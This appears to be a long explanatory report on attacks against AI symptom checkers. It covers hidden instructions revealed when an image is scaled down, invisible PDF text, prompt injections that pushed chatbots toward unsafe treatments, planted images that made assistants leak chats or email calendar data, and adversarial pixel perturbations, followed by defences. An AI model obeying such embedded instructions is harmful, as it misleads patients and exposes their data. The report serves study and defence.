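*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrated attacks in which a hidden message appears when a product shrinks a picture. They worked on several products in use, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. In Google's Vertex AI Studio, the screen still showed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one with the message. The firm had to work out how each product shrank its images, so a picture made for one product may not work on another. Trail of Bits did not test a health tool, and the companies may have changed their products since August 2025.

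Shrinking an image can also make an attack fail. Like a false label, an instruction in ordinary lettering probably has little effect once its letters are too small for the encoder to read.

### The sixth question on the quiz

Documents can hide text in a separate layer. A PDF file contains instructions for drawing the page and may also contain text that software can extract directly, which does not have to match what the page shows. This matters for symptom checkers because many people upload test results and doctors' notes, often as PDFs.

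*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, November 2026) describes a test with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained an invisible sixth question, an ordinary quadratic equation. Other hidden text contained instructions for the AI to identify its provider and version, produce a cryptographic signature, and include a phrase from *The Shining*. Howard's team gave each version to the AI assistants Claude and Codex and asked for a complete set of worked answers.

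Both assistants solved the sixth question, and neither visibly followed the more unusual requests. Claude noted that the question was missing from the printed page and said it had answered the question for completeness. Codex said it treated embedded notes to an AI as content, not instructions, but it still solved the extra question.

Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They distinguish a model that detects where text comes from and one that detects only familiar attacks. A hidden request for a signature resembles a known attack, while an extra equation on a quiz looks like part of the assignment. If the assistants had refused the odd requests because of their source, they should also have left out the equation. However, they may have classified the equation as harmless, and Howard recorded only one run for each assistant and version.

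A hidden line in a lab report might be just as ordinary, such as a request to comment on a particular supplement. The reader might then assume that the chatbot had raised the subject itself.

### Instructions that outlast one answer

An instruction can influence later replies because it stays in the conversation. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured this with text alone in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in December. They simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

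The 12 scenarios included a patient with diabetes, a patient with a tension headache and a pregnant woman with nausea. Each conversation had six turns. In the third, when the patient asked for treatment, the researchers' software added instructions to the message before the model received it. Some instructions used details of the case to promote a product such as red ginseng. Others cited invented guidelines or research reviews to support dangerous treatments, such as giving the pregnant woman thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

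An attack succeeded if the model recommended the unsafe treatment at the fourth turn. This happened in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an injection. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 conversations, but refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts.

At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the unsafe recommendation was still present in 75 of the 108 conversations, or 69.4%. The rate was 86.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 83.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 38.9% for Claude 3 Haiku. Ordinary error accounts for part of this. In the opioid scenarios, unsuitable advice appeared at the sixth turn in 18 of 36 conversations with an injection and in 10 of 36 without one.

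The Korean experiment on larger models, described earlier, is part of the same study. It included only five attempts per model, all in the thalidomide scenario, with a single injection at the first turn. The injected material affected all four turns for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it affected an average of 2.8 turns in the four successful attacks. In the fifth attempt, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself.

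These results do not establish that a photograph would have such a lasting effect. The researchers inserted long, plausible text into the patient's message, where requests normally appear. The closest test with images, the preceding-image attack by Clusmann and colleagues, was weaker than the others but showed that one picture can affect the assessment of the next. A user who uploads a planted picture and then asks about a different mole in the same chat may still receive altered advice.

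### Connected records, memory and actions

The main danger from a chatbot that only answers questions is a bad answer. If it can also operate other software, known as tools, the danger depends on what those tools can do. David C compares the worst case to giving the attacker direct access to those tools. The model is a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

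In ChatGPT, for example, memories from a health conversation can carry over to later chats, although OpenAI says ChatGPT does not create memories directly from connected records. ChatGPT can also act through other plugins, which connect it to outside services. OpenAI gives the example of sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data.

Attackers can use images to make general-purpose assistants leak information and take unwanted actions. In 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had a private conversation with GPT-4, then uploaded a cartoon robot with instructions in its speech bubbles to the same chat. The model's reply included a link to an image on Rehberger's server, with a summary of the conversation in the address. When the browser tried to load the image, the server received the summary. Willison reported that Rehberger had told OpenAI about the underlying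 weakness in April 2023.

In the main Trail of Bits demonstration, a user uploaded an apparently harmless picture to the command-line version of Gemini, which could operate other apps through the service Zapier. Shrinking the picture revealed the hidden instructions, and the assistant emailed the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker. The setup approved every action automatically, so the user received no request for confirmation.

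Chatbots have continued to leak data through text since then. Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*, reports that researchers used instructions hidden in encrypted text to extract user chats, locations and other data from Grok.

The table separates the demonstrations from what they suggest about symptom checkers.

| What the assistant can use | Demonstrated with an image | Inferred for a symptom checker |
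|---|---|---|
| The current picture | Models reported cancerous organs as healthy | A chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a mole |
| The current conversation | GPT-4 leaked a summary of a private chat | A leak exposes symptoms that the user typed earlier |
| Medical records | No published case found | A leak exposes diagnoses or medications |
| Memory of past chats | No published case found in a health tool | False information affects advice weeks later |
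| Other apps | Gemini emailed calendar data to an attacker | An assistant sends health data or changes an appointment |

Some inferences in the last column are stronger than others. Leaking symptoms from the current chat would require only the abilities shown in Rehberger's demonstration, though OpenAI may since have blocked that route. Leaking medical records would also require the assistant to retrieve them and send them out. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives a hypothetical example of a user who tricks a poorly secured hospital system into listing all patients with HIV, but with a typed command rather than an image. A consumer chatbot should have access only to the records of the person using it, so a successful attack would expose one patient at a time.

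Product settings also affect the risk. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission before it uses connected records or Apple Health data, but users can turn these prompts off by choosing to always allow access. According to OpenAI, additional safeguards check whether sharing health information through another plugin matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before some sensitive actions. The Trail of Bits setup had no such confirmation step, so the attack's success there does not show that it would work on Health in ChatGPT.

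Assistants are also starting to act without a new question from the user. On 19 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was extending Health to its personal AI agents, with reminders about preventive care and updates based on connected data (Austria, 2026, *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*). If a planted instruction remained in such an agent's memory, it could take effect long after the user uploaded the picture, when they would have little reason to suspect the picture.

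## Pixel changes that a person cannot see

An adversarial perturbation is a computed change to a picture's pixels. Unlike a hidden instruction, which works because the model can read it, a perturbation contains no text, so it also works on the older skin apps.

### The largest error within a limit

Researchers define the attack as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be the picture, written as a list of pixel values, and let *y* be the correct answer. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss as large as possible without changing any pixel value by more than a fixed limit, ε (epsilon):

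maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value *i*

An attacker who wants a particular answer, such as "benign" for a melanoma, instead minimizes the loss for that answer. The limit ε stands in for invisibility because software can check a number more easily than it can predict what a person will notice.

A very simple classifier shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it takes a grey picture of a mole, 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. It multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight of either +0.0002 or −0.0002, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the mole as malignant if the total is above zero. A photograph of a melanoma scores +1.5, which corresponds to an 82% probability of cancer.

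Changing one pixel by one brightness level moves the score by 0.0002. But an attacker who knows the weights can change every pixel by one level, darkening those with positive weights and brightening those with negative weights. All 10,000 changes then lower the score, by a total of 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. Random noise of the same strength raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out and the total change is typically √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02.

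| Change to each pixel | Effect on the score | New score | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.5 | 82% |
| One level, in a random direction | About 0.02 up or down | About +1.5 | About 82% |
| One level, in the computed direction | −2 | −0.5 | 38% |

The computed pattern and the noise change every pixel by the same amount, but the pattern is 100 times as effective. Ordinary camera noise is therefore very unlikely to produce the same error.

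Real models are more complex than this, but Finlayson and colleagues note that researchers generally attribute adversarial examples to the parts of a network that behave linearly. Near any given picture, a network responds to small changes much as the simple classifier does, and an attacker with white-box access can calculate the equivalent of the weights.

### Sixteen levels out of 255

Many studies give the limit as a fraction, such as ε = 16/255, because software often rescales colour values from the range 0 to 255 to the range 0 to 1. A limit of 16/255 lets each colour value change by up to 16 levels on the original scale, or about 6% of the full range. For example, a skin-coloured pixel with red at 200, green at 150 and blue at 125 may end up with red from 184 to 216, green from 134 to 166 and blue from 109 to 141.

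Changes of this size, spread over a photograph, can look like faint grain. They are easier to see on smooth skin or the black margin of a scan than on hair or patterned fabric. *When Background Matters*, which uses this limit, describes its changes as imperceptible, but in its own evaluation three medical interns gave the altered images an average score of 3.5 for how well they preserved the quality of the originals. On that scale, 3 meant noticeable changes in a still readable image and 5 meant no visible difference.

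A lower limit on pixel changes makes them harder to see but weakens the attack. When the researchers halved the limit to 8/255, the attack's score against Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Skin, eye and chest classifiers

The 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues covered three tasks: recognising melanoma in dermoscopic pictures, diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. The researchers built a classifier for each task by retraining a standard image network. They then computed pixel changes to mislead each classifier, using the classifier itself for the white-box attack and a separately trained copy of the same design for the black-box attack.

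They also tested patches, which are images pasted over part of the picture. Anyone can see a patch, so it is not an adversarial perturbation in the sense used here, but an attacker can compute one patch and use it on any picture. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches made from the real images that the classifier most strongly associated with the wrong answer.

| Accuracy | Skin | Eye | Chest |
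|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 87.6% | 91.0% | 94.9% |
| Small pixel changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small pixel changes, black-box | 37.9% | 0.01% | 15.1% |
| Ordinary patch | 67.5% | 78.5% | 92.1% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 1.4% | 3.9% | 9.7% |

In the white-box attacks with small pixel changes, the classifiers were wrong about every image, with an average confidence of 100%. The control shows that covering part of the picture explains only some of the damage from the computed patches.

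However, the black-box attacker had a large advantage because the copy shared the target model's design. This was a fair assumption in 2018, since most successful medical classifiers were built on a few standard networks, but an attacker today cannot train a copy of ChatGPT.

### One pattern for many pictures

The small pixel changes in that experiment were specific to each image, so the attacker needed every picture in advance. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) removed this requirement in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*. They computed a single faint pattern from a set of training images, then added it to images outside that set.

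On 3,015 test pictures of skin lesions, the pattern changed the diagnosis of one widely used type of classifier 92.2% of the time. Random noise of the same overall strength changed it 14.1% of the time. These figures count any change of answer, including from wrong to right, but the classifier was 87.7% accurate before the pictures were altered, so most of the changes the pattern caused must have been from right to wrong.

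The researchers could also choose which diagnosis the pattern produced. A pattern aimed at "melanoma" produced that diagnosis for 94.4% of the pictures, compared with 12.2% under random noise. A pattern aimed at "ordinary mole" produced that diagnosis for 93.3%, but random noise already gave 65.6% because most of the pictures showed ordinary moles. If the pattern never turned a "mole" answer into something else, it changed about 80% of the other answers to "mole" (27.7 / 34.4).

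Malicious software on a phone could add a universal pattern to every upload without analysing the photograph. But patterns computed on one classifier design worked poorly on others. They changed about 45% of skin diagnoses, and patterns aimed at a chosen diagnosis did no better than the baseline. An attacker who did not know which network an app used could therefore disrupt its answers but not choose them.

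Hirano and colleagues found all seven of their network designs vulnerable, but all seven were large. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) tested a small five-layer network in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*. On unaltered dermoscopic images, it was about as accurate as a large standard network (96.4% and 95.2%, respectively). Under a white-box attack, the small network's accuracy fell to 92.6% and the large one's to 43.6%. These figures are for the attack strength that gave the widest gap, so the small network's advantage was smaller at other strengths. A maker of a single-purpose skin app could choose a small network, but a chatbot needs a very large model for everything else users want from it.

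### Attacking a model from outside

The companies behind the main chatbots do not publish their models' internals, so an attacker may use a transfer attack, computing the pixel changes on a vision encoder that anyone can download, such as CLIP. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps: the changes must first alter the output of the chatbot's own encoder, which the attacker has never seen, and the altered output must then affect what the language part writes.

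Both steps can fail, because models base their answers on different parts of a picture. The researchers identified the 20% of image patches that mattered most to CLIP and the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, an open model built on the same CLIP encoder. They divided the number of patches on both lists by the number on at least one list and got 0.112. Two random selections would be expected to score about 0.11, so the patches that mattered most to CLIP were almost no help in predicting which ones mattered most to LLaVA.

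The overlap with LLaVA doubled to 0.223 when the researchers instead used the patches that best matched a written description of the picture. Their attack concentrates its changes on those patches. In a photograph described as "a dark mole on a forearm", it would mostly alter the mole and the arm.

With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the basic attack succeeded on 16.6% of everyday photographs for GPT-4o and 12.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attack counted as successful if another AI model judged that the resulting caption no longer described the original photograph. A stronger version, computed on several open encoders at once, succeeded on 80.0% for GPT-4o, 66.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% for the newer GPT-5.4. The researchers did not report how often the judge would have rejected these models' captions of unaltered photographs. Four AI judges agreed with each other about 90% of the time,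 but the researchers did not compare their judgments with people's on a large scale.

These results make it hard to argue that secrecy protects a model. The attack is designed only to make the description wrong, so the results do not show that an attacker can choose the answer. Captioning a dog as a cat counts as a success, but someone who wants a chatbot to call a melanoma harmless needs one specific error.

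### One hundred chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues also tried their attack on 100 chest X-rays, divided evenly among healthy lungs, COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and lung opacity (a cloudy area on the image). They asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of the four diagnoses, and it got 61% of the altered images wrong.

The researchers call this a 61% attack success rate, but they report no error rate for the same X-rays without the changes. Random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The attack added 21 errors if GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 40 of the 100 unaltered images, or 51 if it misdiagnosed 10.

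Their example has a similar weakness because, as the researchers acknowledge, lung opacity and COVID-19 are hard to tell apart even without an attack. GPT-4.1 correctly diagnosed lung opacity in one unaltered X-ray. After the attack it diagnosed COVID-19, again with high confidence, and described findings to support it. The fluent but false description is still a concern, because a patient could not recognise it as wrong.

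### Changes confined to the background

*When Background Matters*, published in April 2026, presents an attack called MedFocusLeak. Software first outlines the medically important part of the image. The attack then alters only the pixels outside that area, to try to draw the model's attention away from the disease. A doctor could not detect the change by examining the lesion closely.

The researchers used 1,000 medical images from public collections, including dermoscopic pictures, X-rays and several other kinds of scan. They computed the pixel changes using four versions of CLIP and tested them on six other models. The table gives their main score for two kinds of image.

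| Model | Dermoscopy | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-8B (open) | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| QwenVL-7B (open) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision (medical) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| MedVLM-R1 (medical) | 0.42 | 0.38 |

To produce the score, a GPT-4 model compared each answer about the unaltered image with the answer about the altered one and rated the difference from 0 to 1. Its instructions describe 0.7 or more as a successful attack, 0.4 to 0.6 as partial or ambiguous, and 0.2 to 0.3 as a failure. GPT-5's average of 0.51 is therefore not the share of attacks that succeeded. It could mean that nearly every answer changed in some minor or ambiguous way, or that a little under half changed dangerously and the rest hardly changed, which would be a very different risk for a patient.

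The judge also compared the two answers with each other, not with the true diagnosis. If a model was wrong about the original picture and right about the altered one, the attack could still get a high score. Closed models often give different answers to the same input, so a useful control would have been to submit the unaltered picture twice and have the judge score the difference. It is also unclear whether the researchers measured GPT-5's ultrasound scores, because the heading above them includes the word "predicted".

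The ranking is more informative than the individual scores. The attack affected both closed models less than the three most vulnerable open ones. The researchers suggest that models trained to reason step by step resist the attack better, and MedVLM-R1 fits this pattern. But the models also differ in size, training and encoder, and any of these could explain the gap.

### An attacker who controls only the photograph

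In one experiment, the researchers compared the full MedFocusLeak attack with versions that left out part of it. The results appear to show that the attack needs more than a photograph.

| Version of the attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwenVL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Text only | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Image and text | 0.46 | 0.74 |

The "text" in the full attack may be the user's question, since the study's threat model allows the attacker to alter both the question and the picture, and its conclusion refers to changes in both. If so, a skin cream seller who controls only a picture on a website could use only the image-only version. That version scored 0.26 on Gemini, which counts as a failure under the judge's instructions.

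The study's description of its tests suggests otherwise, since the model received the same question with the altered picture as with the original. The attacker also uses text to compute the pixel changes, by writing a false diagnosis on a blank image and using that image as a target. Images from the text-only version had an average similarity to the originals of 0.81, but they would have scored 1 if the attacker had changed only the question. The "text" was therefore probably an input to the pixel calculation rather than a change to the question. If so, the full score of 0.46 applies to an attacker who controls only the photograph.

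That is the more worrying interpretation, but 0.46 is in the partial or ambiguous range. Neither interpretation shows that a photograph alone can reliably make Gemini give the diagnosis an attacker wants.

### From the file to the phone

In most of these experiments, the researchers altered a digital file and submitted it directly. Finlayson and colleagues point out that small pixel changes of this kind require digital access to the image that goes into the model. An attacker targeting the woman with the darkened mole would therefore need malicious software or a prepared picture that she uploads herself.

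The changes must still work after the app processes the photograph. JPEG compression discards fine variation in an image, which includes much of a perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues compressed their altered pictures, the basic attack's success rate fell from 16.6% to 8.4% for GPT-4o, and from 43% to 29% on average across eight models.

Shrinking the photograph can weaken the attacker's changes more. Suppose an attacker changes each pixel of the woman's 4,032-pixel-wide photograph by 16 levels, up or down, independently of its neighbours. If the app shrinks the picture twelvefold by averaging blocks of 144 pixels, the changes mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of 16 / √144, or about 1.3 levels. An attacker who knew the final size could avoid this by changing all the pixels in a block in the same direction. As with text that appears only after shrinking, success depends on knowing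 how a particular product handles images.

A screenshot usually shrinks the picture to fit the screen and saves it again, so it should weaken the changes in much the same way. Photographing a screen or a print adds blur, glare, sensor noise and a slightly different angle. A pattern that changes pixels by only a few brightness levels is unlikely to survive this unless the attacker prepared for it. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* describes how attackers prepare by simulating many lighting conditions and angles and keeping a pattern that works across them. The resulting objects, such as stickers for road signs, are usually visible.

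Finlayson and colleagues argue that medical images are easier targets than road signs because clinics take them in standard positions and lighting. This applies to X-rays and dermatoscope pictures, but much less to a forearm photographed in a kitchen.

### Stickers on the lens and marks on the skin

An attacker can change what the camera records without needing digital access. *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable* reports a test in which researchers attached transparent stickers with a computed pattern to phone cameras. The stickers altered the results of real skin cancer apps, with success rates of 50% to 80%. In every app, melanoma images were more vulnerable than images of ordinary moles. According to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Skin cancer detection apps shown vulnerable to camera sticker hacks*, the test covered three apps, and the sticker was almost invisible.

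This result is the strongest evidence that a computed pattern can survive a phone's own processing, since the light passes through the sticker before the camera software handles the picture. But the apps were classifiers, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. The attacker also needs access to the victim's phone, although someone trying to deceive an insurer's app can use their own.

There is much less evidence on computed marks placed on the skin itself. Ordinary coloured stickers may mislead some classifiers. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* reports that, in a set of International Skin Imaging Collaboration pictures, coloured patches appeared next to about half of the benign lesions and almost none of the malignant ones. A classifier trained on these pictures could learn that a patch means "benign". Someone who knew this could put a coloured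 sticker beside a melanoma before photographing it. This would be a staged misleading photograph rather than an adversarial perturbation, because it involves no computation.

### Compared with a written word

Written text has clear advantages for attacking a chatbot. In the study by Güler and colleagues, a single false word made three 2026 models answer incorrectly almost every time. The dermoscopy scores for MedFocusLeak come from different images and measure something else, so they are not directly comparable, but they indicate a much less reliable attack.

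| | Written text | Computed pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Using an image editor | Programming, or the ability to run published code |
| Choice of answer | The attacker writes it | Uncertain on closed models |
| Effect on closed chatbots | Near-total in the skin study | Partial or ambiguous on medical images, stronger on everyday captions |
| Effect on older skin apps | No effect through its meaning | Very strong if the attacker knows the network |
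| Visibility | Readable unless faint or in the metadata | Faint grain, or nothing noticeable |

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. The grounding-driven attack takes about ten seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics card, and several research groups have published their code. It is harder to predict whether the changes will work on a closed model after the picture has gone through unknown processing, and the attacker can find out only by testing.

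Pixel changes make more sense than added text when the attacker expects someone to inspect the picture. An insurance reviewer would notice the word "benign" beside a mole, and software that searches for text could remove it, but a perturbed photograph contains no added text to find. Hidden text makes more sense for the skin cream seller, because few people will inspect the picture and the attack succeeds only if the chatbot names one particular product, which the text can specify.

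## Defences and how far they hold

The maker of a symptom checker can add defences where pictures arrive, inside the model, or where the product turns the model's answer into advice. Most defences help with only one or two of the four kinds of problem image.

| Defence | What it can help with |
|---|---|
| Quality check | Misleading photographs that are blurred, dark or badly framed |
| Metadata stripping | False labels and embedded instructions stored outside the pixels |
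| Re-encoding | Adversarial perturbations, and some very small or faint text |
| Text masking | False labels and embedded instructions in the picture |
| Provenance check | Pictures that somebody edited or generated |
| Robust encoder, randomised smoothing | Adversarial perturbations |
| Instruction ranking | Embedded instructions |
| Warning prompt | False labels and embedded instructions |
| Second reading with the text masked | False labels and embedded instructions |
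| Limited access to records and tools | Embedded instructions |
| Rule against ruling out care, human review | All four kinds |

Attackers who know about a defence can design an attack to beat it. This is called an adaptive attack, and it may succeed where every older attack failed.

### Before the picture reaches the model

A quality check asks the user for another photograph if it finds blur, glare or poor framing. Saade and colleagues trained patients to take better photographs and found that these helped. But a check as strict as the three dermatologists who reviewed the SCIN cases would reject more than half of such submissions. A fixed brightness threshold would also reject more photographs of dark skin, which phones tend to underexpose. These checks do little to stop an attacker, because a sharp picture with a false label passes, and its sharpness makes the label easier to read.

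Stripping a photograph's metadata removes captions and other stored text, including false labels like those Güler and colleagues inserted. It would also delete the date, which might have revealed that the woman with the darkened mole had uploaded last year's picture. Software can keep the date by first copying it into a field that accepts only dates. An attacker who knows about the stripping will write the false label in the picture instead.

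Re-encoding weakens computed pixel changes, and JPEG compression roughly halved the success rate of the basic grounding-driven attack on GPT-4o. Attackers can prepare for this by including compression and shrinking in their calculations, much as they prepare stickers for different lighting and angles. A product could vary the final size at random, but an attacker can then look for changes that work across a range of sizes. Heavier compression also removes fine detail from honest users' photos of small moles. Two simple measures should help against text that appears only after shrinking. The software can average all the pixels in each block instead of keeping one, and the app can show the user the smaller picture that the model will receive.

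A provenance check relies on a signed record of a picture's origin and edits, which some cameras and editing programs attach to the file. If somebody later alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. This would help an online pharmacy whose customers may edit pictures of themselves. However, the check would still pass if someone used a signing camera to photograph a generated picture on a screen, or a real mole with a paper label beside it. Many genuine photographs have no record, so a tool that required one would turn away many users. The check also has to run before metadata stripping, which deletes the record.

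### Masking the words

A text detector can find lettering in a picture and cover it before the picture reaches the model. With the images that Güler and colleagues used, perfect masking would have restored the three models' accuracy from zero to its unaided level of 58% to 62%, but masking cannot improve a model's own reading of the skin.

A text detector has to examine the picture at the size the model receives, or it will miss text that appears only when the picture is shrunk. It may also miss handwriting, faint letters and words on curved surfaces. An attacker who can test pictures on the product will look for lettering that the vision encoder reads but the detector misses.

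Masking fails honest users when the answer depends on text in the photograph. If the woman photographs a box of tablets and asks whether she can take them with ibuprofen, masking the text removes the drug's name and dose. Masking the text of a lab report leaves only the grid lines. Even in a skin photograph, the mask may hide the ruler numbers that show a mole's size, or a lesion inside a tattoo.

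A product can reduce this drawback by treating skin photographs and documents differently. In a skin photograph, it can mask any words, tell the user what it masked and ask who wrote it. For a document, it can display the extracted text and ask the user to confirm it. An attacker would then prefer documents, because the model has to read the words in them. Converting each page of a PDF to an image would remove invisible text, such as the sixth question in Howard's algebra quiz, but faint text printed on the page would remain.

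### Training the encoder against pixel changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist perturbations by including them in its training. It combines two optimisation problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ], subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The inner part is the attack described in the previous section. The outer part adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the error the attack causes. Developers repeat the two steps over many pictures.

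Training a whole vision-language model this way would take a lot of computation, so researchers usually concentrate on the encoder. Most large vision-language models use CLIP as their encoder, according to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026). *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes retraining CLIP's encoder once and swapping it for the original in models such as LLaVA. The researchers tested the result on classification, captioning and questions about images, without retraining for each task.

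*Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that brief adversarial retraining caused large performance drops on unaltered images. The paper's own encoder, trained on perturbed images from the beginning, kept its general abilities, but training from scratch requires far more computing. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also lists defences that are applied when the model is used and do not change its weights. In skin photographs, an encoder trained to ignore faint differences may also ignore a faint second shade of brown, which can be a sign of melanoma. A developer would need to measure this effect on medical photographs.

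An informed attacker can exceed the limit ε used in training, though the image may then look visibly grainy, or can add text to the image instead. Dark letters on pale skin change pixels by far more than ε, and an encoder must still be able to read text to be useful.

### A mathematical guarantee and its limits

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. When there are only two possible answers, no alteration can reverse the result if its total size is less than

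*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The total size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

For example, the simple mole classifier from the previous section used 10,000 pixels and gave a melanoma a score of +1.5. With noise of 64 brightness levels, about 88% of the noisy copies would still score as malignant. Φ⁻¹(0.88) is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers changes with a total size of up to 64 × 1.17 ≈ 75 levels. The attack that reversed the classifier's answer changed every pixel by one level, so its total size was √10,000 = 100, which is outside the guarantee.

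The problem is worse for larger pictures. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so changing each by one level makes an alteration of size 582. Even if 99.9% of noisy copies agreed, noise of 64 levels would guarantee the answer only against alterations up to size 198. An attacker who changes every value by 16 levels, a common limit, can make an alteration of size about 9,300.

Stronger noise extends the guarantee but hides more of the mole, and 64 levels is already a quarter of the brightness range. Classifying hundreds or thousands of copies also takes time and computing power. The software estimates *p* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. The guarantee is only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. Smoothing suits a classifier with fixed categories better than a chatbot that writes free text.

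### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

Developers defend against embedded instructions by training models to rank commands by their source. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training dataset for this purpose. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the developer, the user and tool outputs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* reports that a version of GPT-5 mini trained on the dataset became significantly better at resisting malicious instructions in tool outputs.

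This ranking is hard to apply to photographs. A photograph arrives in the user's own message, so a command printed in it may seem to have the user's authority. Sometimes the user does want the model to act on the text, as when a patient photographs a sheet of aftercare instructions and asks for help following them. A model that treated all text in pictures as untrusted would be less useful to that patient. The ranking also doesn't protect against false labels, because they contain no commands.

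Developers now publish some results of this work. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the following figures from tests of Anthropic's models in 2026.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding task | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
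| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

The graphical-interface test is probably the closest to a test with photographs, because agents that operate a screen usually receive it as an image. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 86% of the attacks would have worked within ten attempts. Fewer than that had worked even after 200, so some tasks or attacks must have failed almost every time. An attacker who posts pictures online also gets many attempts, one for each person who uploads one.

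Some safeguards look for commands in images. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes classifiers in Anthropic's browser agent that scan text, images and interface elements, and reports an attack success rate of 1%. Anthropic explains that the test used an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work, so the result is weaker evidence about new techniques.

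Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that OpenAI had published injection tests for one type of task and Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for direct injection and higher rates when attacks arrive through tools and outside content. No developer appears to have published a separate figure for instructions inside photographs that users upload. Recent models are clearly harder to hijack than those of 2024, but it is uncertain how much of the improvement carries over to photographs of symptoms.

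### A warning in the prompt

A warning is very easy to add. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested one at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a nonexistent laboratory test or disease. They gave the cases to six language models as text only, and counted an answer as an error if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

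The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It reduced the average error rate by a third, from 66% to 44%. The error rate of GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%.

Another Mount Sinai study, also in text, tested short safety reminders against unsafe instructions. The reminders reduced harmful choices across 20 models from 16.6% to 10.1%, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*. The largest improvement came in an experiment described by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Researchers asked models to write notes telling people to avoid Tylenol and take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. GPT models complied every time. When told they could refuse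 and asked to recall the relevant facts first, they rejected the request and gave the right reason in 94% of cases.

These models could check the claim against information they already had, but a model given a photo of an unfamiliar mole has only its own interpretation of the image, which may be weak. This may be why warnings did so little in the pathology study with simulated handwriting. Clusmann and colleagues tried an ethical reminder against hidden instructions, and it helped only one of four models.

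A stronger warning could also lead a model to dismiss true information, such as the doctors' notes that helped GPT-4.1 in the Yale evaluation.

### When the attacker knows the defence
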